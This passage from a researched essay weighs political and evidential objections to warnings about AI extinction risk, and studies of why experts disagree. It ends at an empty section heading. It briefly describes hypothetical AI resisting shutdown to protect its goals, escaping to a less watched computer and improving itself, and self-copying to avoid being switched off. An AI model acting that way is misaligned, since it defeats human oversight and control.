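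Etzioni also printed comments from the fellows, one of whom anonymously called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI. The fellow reasoned that Bostrom's institute existed to find threats to humanity and so found them everywhere. Such an interest is a reason to check Bostrom's argument more carefully, but it doesn't show where the argument is wrong.

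Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions ignored AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that nobody would tell nuclear engineers to stop studying meltdowns just because nuclear power might produce cheap electricity. They were right that AI's benefits do not make the hazard less likely, but those benefits do matter to anyone deciding whether to slow the technology down.

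### Seth Baum's warning about manufactured doubt

In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether companies might deliberately spread doubt about AI risk. He compared AI with tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming. He thought AI companies could have a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation. He also expected such a campaign to work well, because nobody could prove that superintelligence was possible or dangerous, and because there were already so many sincere sceptics that companies would not need to invent any.

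Baum had evidence of a motive and an opportunity for a campaign, but not of a campaign itself. He had nothing like the tobacco companies' private memos, and he judged scepticism up to then to be "mostly honest intellectual debate". Companies did lobby, and *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists a June 2017 news report headlined "IBM is telling Congress not to fear the rise of an AI 'overlord'". But IBM was speaking openly for itself, whereas the tobacco companies had worked through a research committee that was meant to look independent.

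Some of the industry's money also supported work on AI safety. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial, and later that year he co-founded OpenAI, which presented safety as one of its purposes. Baum's paper is therefore best read as a forecast of what companies might do once regulation threatened them. It gave no reason to distrust Davis or Brooks, and using it that way would have meant dismissing them on political grounds.

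### Was AI simply too weak to worry about?

There is a simpler explanation for the cool reception. AI could do very little for most of this period, and people who predicted rapid progress had an embarrassing record. Burck's 1964 article includes forecasts by Samuel and by two other pioneers of AI, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. With one forecast each from Wiener and Joy, they turned out as follows:

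| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | A computer beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| Wiener's friends, 1960: master-level chess in 10 to 25 years | A computer earned a US master's title in 1983, within the range |
| Minsky, 1964: perhaps a reasonable conversation with a computer in 10 years | Around 2020, more than 45 years late |
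| Samuel, 1964: managers may discuss problems with computers, almost as with employees, in about 20 years | The 2020s, roughly 40 years late |
| Joy, 2000: the breakthrough to nanotechnology's "assemblers" is quite likely within 20 years | It had not happened by 2020 |

Someone who knew this record in 2014 had good reason to doubt that superintelligence was near. Sceptics' forecasts were also unreliable. In 2000, Brown and Duguid thought that computers were about as far as ever from a five-year-old's language and common sense, and that robots' inability to learn would hold them back for a long time. They were right about the machines of 2000, but learning systems transformed the field in the 2010s, and by the early 2020s computers could hold fluent conversations.

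If sceptics doubted the dangers of AI because the technology was weak, they should also have doubted its promises, and they should have become more worried as it improved. Brooks doubted both, since he expected slow progress of every kind. Samuel fits the explanation less well, because he expected computers to converse with managers and design more powerful computers, yet he was sure that people would stay in control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known example of someone who became more worried as AI improved. He had thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and he began to warn about it publicly in 2023, after seeing how good the new systems were. In 2020 Etzioni listed signs that would change his mind by showing that human-level AI was approaching, including self-driving cars, and he expected ample time after they appeared to design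 "off switches".

Most of the scepticism about AI risk before 2023 was probably due to the limited abilities of AI systems at the time, and politics explains little of it. Those limits were still a poor excuse for insulting the people who studied the risk, including by giving an award to mock them.

Suppose an observer in 2016 gave superintelligence a 7.5% chance of arriving by 2041, and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. The chance of such a catastrophe in those 25 years would be 0.075 × 0.15, or about 1%. That is low enough to justify most AI researchers working on something else, but far too high to justify all of them doing so.

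The answer also depends on how long it takes to make such a system safe. Ng and Etzioni assumed that researchers could start when the danger was closer. Wiener argued in 1960 that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with the machines' performance, because it might otherwise come too late. When Amodei asked developers to slow down in 2026, one of his reasons was that this understanding was falling behind.

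## What political objections have been made to AI risk arguments since 2023?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and together the two documents brought a dispute among specialists into public debate.

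The May statement gave no mechanism or probability for extinction, so critics had little to discuss except who had signed it and whether preventing extinction deserved to be a priority. Most of the best-known replies were about attention, money, ideology or power.

### Distraction from present harms

The distraction argument is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI is causing now. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to the March letter. They objected that the letter addressed none of these present harms, such as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce.

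In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The philosopher Huw Price quotes its conclusion in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editorial also argued that such talk encourages countries to race one another and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion.

One objection is that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms, since a legislature passes few laws about AI in a year and a newspaper has one front page. Some people who warn of extinction do seem to think that it should always come first. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Legislators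 who reasoned that way would never address surveillance. But the Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people can discuss both.

Even if discussing extinction is a distraction, whether people should stop depends on how likely extinction is. A distraction that would be foolish for a one-in-a-billion hazard could be sensible for a one-in-twenty hazard. Price and Matthew Connelly made this objection to the editorial in *Nature and the machines*, arguing that *Nature* had not considered the consequences of being wrong. In 2025 Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a more careful version of the distraction argument, which recommended that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks but still try to understand the existential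 one.

### Is there evidence of distraction?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, whose account of the argument for existential risk appeared earlier, also examined the arguments against it. Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves;
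- it helps companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to focus their proposals on AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harms AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They accept that investment in generative AI soared, but think ChatGPT's success explains this more simply. Executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries, usually by playing risks down. As for politicians, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported,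 but allow that some trade-offs are possible.

The examples show that politicians did not forget about present harms, but they cannot rule out that politicians would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which gives readers a reason to look for counterexamples.

The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York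 Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was in the next ten years, and how significant it would be. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have made people less worried about present harms. The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed the ratings of those harms:

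| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not tested | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | not tested | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | not tested | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the third study a 95% confidence interval for that rating from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. In every group, people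 also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

These experiments test whether reading a few headlines makes people less worried about present harms minutes later. Gebru and *Nature* raised a broader concern. Participants could rate every harm highly, but legislators have limited time and must choose which harms to address. The control group saw no headlines, so the experiments also didn't test the effect of a story about extinction replacing one about biased software, as may happen on a real front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple version of the argument but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

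Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their main subject. The share about AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share about AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva also points out that most AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards or stop, cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no such trigger for racial discrimination, so a company can comply with its framework even if its product discriminates against Black users.

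This is a strong point about what companies and researchers count as safety. It doesn't show that safety research displaced ethics research, because the total number of papers nearly tripled over the same period, so both fields could have grown. Silva's definition of safety also includes work on how AI systems function internally and on preventing misuse, much of which has little to do with extinction.

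American state governments may be paying more attention to AI's promise than to its dangers. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. They found that the reports emphasised benefits over risks, and that their discussion of risks tended to be brief and unspecific.

### Extinction as a business strategy

A second group of critics argues that AI companies benefit from warning that their own product could kill everyone. One argument is that the warning is good marketing, since a technology that could end civilisation must be powerful enough to invest in. Another is that it invites regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. A licensing system, for example, might cost OpenAI little but ruin a start-up. A 2023 article in The Conversation noted that many prominent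 supporters of regulation had ties to established AI companies. It also noted that competitors could copy ChatGPT from published research, which would give OpenAI a reason to want other barriers to competition.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that regulatory capture is easier in AI because innovation is rapid, regulators know less than the industry, and resources are concentrated in a few companies. It warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public from a technological threat may instead expose the public to capture.

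In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. Cigarette makers responded to evidence of present harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril says AI companies respond by warning of a much greater future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. The main evidence is about timing and conduct. The letters of 2023 appeared while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and none of the executives who signed the March letter paused. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United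 States. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

Some facts outside Kayser-Bril's article support its argument. Elon Musk, the best-known executive to sign the March letter, had founded his own AI company that same month. However, the European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, with obligations for AI used in hiring and lending, so if the warnings were meant to stop the Act, they failed. Kayser-Bril also writes that earlier official lists of AI risks, such as American documents from 2016, never mentioned societal collapse. But the White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described the fear that superintelligent machines could cause human extinction, although it concluded that this should have little effect on current policy.

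The comparison with tobacco also lacks evidence like the cigarette companies' private memos. Kayser-Bril mentions a possible secret meeting but thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. Parts of the industry also still use the original tobacco strategy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines a well-known 2024 article that called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had business affiliations that the article did not disclose, and one was a vice president of AI research at Meta. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used the distraction argument. Companies with different strategies profit from different messages, so "the industry's interest" explains both alarm and reassurance.

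David Sacks made almost the same accusation as Kayser-Bril from the other side of politics. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed the company for a rush of state laws. Kayser-Bril wants governments to regulate present harms, whereas Sacks thinks they already regulate too much.

If the leading companies wanted rules on catastrophic risk to keep competitors out, they should have welcomed California's vetoed bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The bill applied only to the largest models, so most of the burden would have fallen on these companies and not on start-ups. They may still want other rules that would keep competitors out, which is a good reason not to let them draft the regulations.

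Another objection is that the signatories do not behave as if they believe what they signed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that if industry leaders really thought their next systems might kill everyone, they should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. The usual reply is that if one company withdrew, less careful competitors would carry on. This reply may be sincere, but it also suits the companies' interests, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they believe it. A chief executive's conduct is not evidence of what the professors who signed believe, many of whom did not run a company.

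### Insiders who paid for their warnings

The company-interest objection works best against people who profit from AI, but some of those who gave warnings left jobs or risked money to do so. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take the equity away. That July, Swoboda and colleagues report, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements restricted employees from alerting the authorities to safety risks. A company that saw every mention of danger as good marketing would have no reason to impose such restrictions, though the complaint is consistent with a company that likes to talk about danger when it controls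 the message.

As with the insiders in the earlier table, a warning from someone who sacrifices something to give it deserves more weight than a chief executive's. Some speakers sacrificed more than others. Hinton was 75 and had a long career behind him. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging app, told Fast Company that his publicity was an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not shown up when Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell took real risks much earlier in their careers. According to Time magazine, Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about the biases of language models, though Google says she resigned.

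Whittaker may be right that Hinton should have supported them, but that has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control. Gebru's sacrifice is good evidence that she meant what she said about bias, but it does not make her a better judge of extinction risk.

### The "TESCREAL" objection

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also object to the ideas behind the warnings. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists favour using technology to enhance people, while extropians and cosmists look forward to minds very different from ours spreading into space. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community devoted to better reasoning, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

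*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarises the argument that the drive to build AI with general abilities comes from a tradition rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement behind it. According to the page, the movement's members use words such as "safety" to avoid answering for the harm they do. On this account, the promise of paradise and the threat of extinction go together, because a technology that could produce one could produce the other, and both make the people who build it seem very important. Gebru and Torres therefore put those who warn about AI and those who want to speed it up in the same camp.

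Silva also argues that a definition of catastrophe limited to threats to the entire species would exclude slavery and colonialism. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a review of the dispute between the two camps, reports that other critics suspect rich people worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm certain to affect them.

The most detailed reply is Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, which accepts that the label points to assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will help determine the future. But people can share assumptions without sharing a creed, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections without belonging to one movement. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

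Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of the distant future, because most people now alive would die, while someone who thinks this is impossible will worry more about climate change. Torres rejects the ideology but still favours a moratorium on AI research.

Rejecting the warning because of its origins would be the genetic fallacy. Eugenicists such as Francis Galton and Karl Pearson helped found modern statistics, but their views on eugenics don't make correlations less reliable. The warning is also decades older than effective altruism and longtermism, since Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that machines might pursue the wrong goal.

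The ideology objection is more useful as a criticism of researchers' independence and priorities. If most people who study extinction risk belong to the same communities and depend on the same donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. People's values also affect how much present harm they will tolerate to reduce a future risk, and those with different values are entitled to a say.

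### Objections from investors and the right

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, rejected the warnings in two essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a week after the extinction statement, he argued that AI will not develop a wish to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code, not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival. This is an objection to the evidence, but it does not address the usual argument, which is that a system would resist being switched off to protect its goal, even without a survival instinct. Andreessen also compared people who worry about AI to an apocalyptic cult.

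In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowdown of AI would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. He therefore opposed both the existential risk and the AI ethics camps, which accuse each other of distraction.

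The lives that could be lost by delaying advanced AI are a serious consideration. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 6 million more deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8 million of the people now alive, on average. With these invented figures, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points, even if we ignore future generations. Andreessen's argument therefore holds only if the risk is tiny or a delay would not reduce it.

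Others on the right fear that measures to reduce AI risk would give governments too much power. Peter Thiel, another technology investor, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that constant talk of existential risk could persuade people to accept a totalitarian world government. His concern has some basis, since a worldwide halt to advanced AI would need inspectors with access to data centres and some way to punish countries that cheat. Brennan reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it.

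Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" emphasizes who the campaigners are and who pays them. In August 2025 he also made a factual argument. Warnings had predicted that one leading AI would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind, he said, but several companies' models remained close together. That was a reasonable objection to one scenario. But a swarm of AI agents can be dangerous even if several companies know how to build one, and according to Amodei, self-improvement had begun across the industry by September 2026.

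Andreessen, Sacks and Trump, who has called the fear of AI a hoax, all argue that a slowdown would let China win. The argument has most force when the danger is real. Suppose that rushed American AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, careful American AI 4%, and Chinese AI 15%. If the United States does not slow down, it has an 80% chance of getting there first, but if it does, only 40%. The total risk is then

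- without a slowdown: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%
- with a slowdown: 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 15% = 10.6%

With these invented numbers, the United States would give up its lead for almost no extra safety. If both countries were as careful as the slower American developers, the risk would be 4%. The argument about China is therefore a good reason to doubt that one country should slow down alone, but it supports an agreement between the two.

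### Could people simply stop a dangerous AI?

Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular arguments about whether anyone needs to prepare for superintelligence. One is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so it is enough to guard against those familiar failings. They agree that this would prevent many accidents. But if every possible mistake counts as a human failing, the argument is true by definition and gives no guidance, because people would still have to study a disaster to know which kinds of carelessness could lead to it.

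The other argument is that people would have many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's simple answer to a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he was warning of existential risk from the misuse of AI. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would want to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. They also objected, in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around them.

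Swoboda and colleagues think the later opportunities to intervene are unreliable because a superintelligence could probably get around them. The earlier ones look more promising, but they depend on somebody deciding to stop. Campaigners for a pause also agree with "Don't build one." Pinker gives a reason to expect that people will avoid the danger, but the campaigners reply that companies are trying to build a superintelligence.

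Some critics dispute the central argument for AI risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges recent versions of the claim that capable AI systems would tend to seek power, and argues that the case for this risk should be as strong as governments' interest in it.

### What each objection would show

Most of these objections could be correct without reducing the hazard. Some become more important if AI is as powerful as the warnings imply. A company or government that controlled such a technology would be more dangerous than an ordinary monopoly. The table shows each objection's target and what would follow if the objection were correct.

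| Objection | Target | What it would show if true |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI would not tend to seek power | Evidence | The hazard is less likely |
| People could stop a dangerous AI in time | Evidence | The hazard is less likely, provided that someone acts |
| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Policy | Present harms need more attention, and how much more depends on the size of the risk |
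| Companies profit from alarm | Source | Their warnings deserve less weight, but independent ones do not |
| Companies would capture the regulators | Policy | Companies should not design the rules |
| Signatories do not act on their stated beliefs | Source | Some are insincere, or feel unable to leave the race |
| The concern comes from eugenics and related movements | Allies | Its supporters' agreement and priorities need outside scrutiny |
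| A "Doomer Industrial Complex" pays for the alarm | Allies | The campaign is less independent than it looks |
| Delay costs lives | Policy | A slowdown must reduce the risk enough to justify those deaths |
| Controls would concentrate power | Policy | Any remedy needs limits on those who enforce it |
| China would overtake the United States | Policy | A slowdown by one country may achieve little |

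## Do experts disagree about AI risk because of politics?

When experts explain at length why they do or don't expect a catastrophe from AI, they mostly disagree about what AI will do and whether people could stop it. They seldom bring up each other's motives. Their views vary somewhat with their jobs, but that may be because people choose jobs that fit their views. Researchers have rarely asked AI experts about their party politics, so the evidence for or against a political explanation is mostly indirect.

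### Reasoning chains from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a show with interviews that usually last two or three hours. Its guests include many of the best-known people on each side of the AI debate. The analysis had four steps:

1. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third model combined the summaries.
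2. The two models split each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They included premises that a guest had left unsaid but that the argument needed. The third model again made the final choice.
3. The models sorted the conclusions by topic and labelled each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. They compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by other guests on the same topic, and looked for premises that could not both be true.

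Koçak and colleagues call a conclusion and its premises a reasoning chain. They found 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral). Some disagreements would disappear if the speakers settled a deeper one, so Koçak and colleagues counted the deepest, or "root", disagreements separately. The table gives their results for existential risk:

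| Type of premise | What it states | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | 39% | 19% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 11% | 26% |
| Causal | One thing leads to another | 29% | 40% |
| Definitional | What a term covers | 5% | 4% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

Forecasts and causal beliefs account for two-thirds of the root disagreements, although they make up only 40% of the premises. Values account for about a ninth. The models could detect clashes of values, since values account for 30% of the root disagreements about AI's effect on human relationships.

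This is good evidence about what the guests dispute, but weaker evidence about why they hold their beliefs. In cultural cognition, people's values influence their beliefs about facts. Americans who disagree about climate change, for example, rarely disagree about whether floods are bad. If politics influenced experts' beliefs about AI, it could produce the same pattern as in the table. Koçak and colleagues accept this limit and make no claim about why speakers argue as they do.

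The study bears more directly on political dismissal. On this podcast, at least, most of the optimists gave reasons that a pessimist could answer.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives two extreme estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Koçak and colleagues compared what the two men said on the podcast and found three root disagreements:

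- **A forecast.** LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. Developers will build a system as smart as a cat first and add safeguards as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, to modify themselves eventually, and to come into contact with malicious people.
- **A causal belief.** LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure leaves no second chance.
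- **A fact about history.** LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy's point about second chances implies that this record does not apply.

Four other disagreements depend on the first. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades of refinement, while Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. If they agreed on how gradually AI would improve, they would have much less reason to argue over which comparison fits.

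Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, and neither mentions the other side's motives in his argument. LeCun worked for Meta, which had a commercial interest in reassuring people about AI, but his argument about gradual progress can be tested against later evidence.

Even Marc Andreessen, who has compared people who worry about AI to an apocalyptic cult, gave reasons of this kind on the podcast. He argued that the warnings make no testable predictions, and that they are contradictory because they describe an AI clever enough to destroy the world but too stupid to understand its instructions. In another episode, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific way an AI could find security flaws, escape to a less closely watched computer and improve itself there. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men disagree at root about whether the argument for catastrophe is testable and whether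 it is coherent.

### How often guests attacked motives

The appendix sorts the chains about existential risk into 70 types of argument and counts each type. Of roughly 100 optimistic chains, one attributes the alarm to status anxiety among prominent men used to being the smartest person around, and another compares predictions of doom to a religion. Four are objections to policy, on the grounds that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out more concrete concerns.

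The pessimists were no more restrained. Six of their roughly 115 chains concern complacency and denial, including the charge that researchers reason badly about the danger because it unsettles them. This charge also explains why opponents hold a belief without showing that the belief is wrong.

These counts probably understate how often experts attack each other's motives. The models worked from summaries, which could easily omit a passing insult. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared them with the summaries, not the recordings. A long, friendly interview also encourages people to explain themselves, so an expert who is patient with Fridman may still be scornful on social media.

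### Two months of argument

If experts disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, discussion might bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had already tried this in April and May 2023. Its report *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants were specialists in the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, like those who assessed the origin of COVID-19. The institute asked them to work out together why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds.

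At the start, the median concerned participant estimated a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic estimated 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future.

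The two groups agreed more when asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of disasters, including a collapse in population or well-being. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result because even the people called sceptics thought a catastrophe quite possible eventually. The sceptics' doubts were largely about its timing and form.

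Fairly small honest disagreements can produce a gap as wide as the one between 20% and 0.12%. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each step a 72.5% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 20% for all five (0.725⁵), while someone who gives each step 26% arrives at 0.12% (0.26⁵). Their estimates differ by less than a factor of three at each step but by a factor of almost 170 overall.

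Their failure to agree does not show that politics was at work either, because the two groups trusted different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. The specialists gave more weight to what is unusual about AI. People who distrust a kind of argument will not change their minds much after hearing more of it.

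Events have since tested some of the shorter-term forecasts. The collaboration followed a larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the summer of 2022. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both superforecasters and specialists had badly underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. This weakens the case for relying on past rates of change in this field. It is weaker evidence about whether a capable AI would escape control, the other half of the dispute.

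The institute also launched a standing panel of AI experts in 2025, and it first reported one of the panel's early forecasts in a way that could mislead readers. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reported a 23% probability that "rapid" progress would best describe AI in 2030. But the experts had been asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and their average answer was 23%. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

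### Does knowing the arguments make experts worry?

Severin Field offers another explanation, that many AI experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the tendency to seek resources and survival. The argument for existential risk relies on this tendency, but 63% of the experts had never heard of the term or knew only its name. (According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", which means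 supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew that term agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that AI risk is overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. It is also unclear whether experts worry because they have read about safety or read about it because they were already worried.

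The sample makes this problem worse. Safety researchers were about 9% of those who gave their occupation. They know the jargon from their work, and they were much less inclined than anyone else to call the risks overstated. Their average agreement was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If safety researchers averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.1, a rough calculation shows that the safety researchers alone would produce a correlation of about 0.22, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's answers.

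Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to look for a cause. Each participant read one randomly chosen passage: Stuart Russell on AI's goals, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article. None of the passages clearly changed participants' views. Fewer than 30 people read each one, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and years of study might change views more than five minutes of reading.

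A few answers were openly political. In response to the reading, one participant complained that the United States was copying Europe's "incredibly stupid behavior" by restricting AI while enemy nations overtook it. Other complaints Field quotes were about evidence, such as that extending a line on a graph is a weak way to predict the future.

### What thousands of AI researchers say

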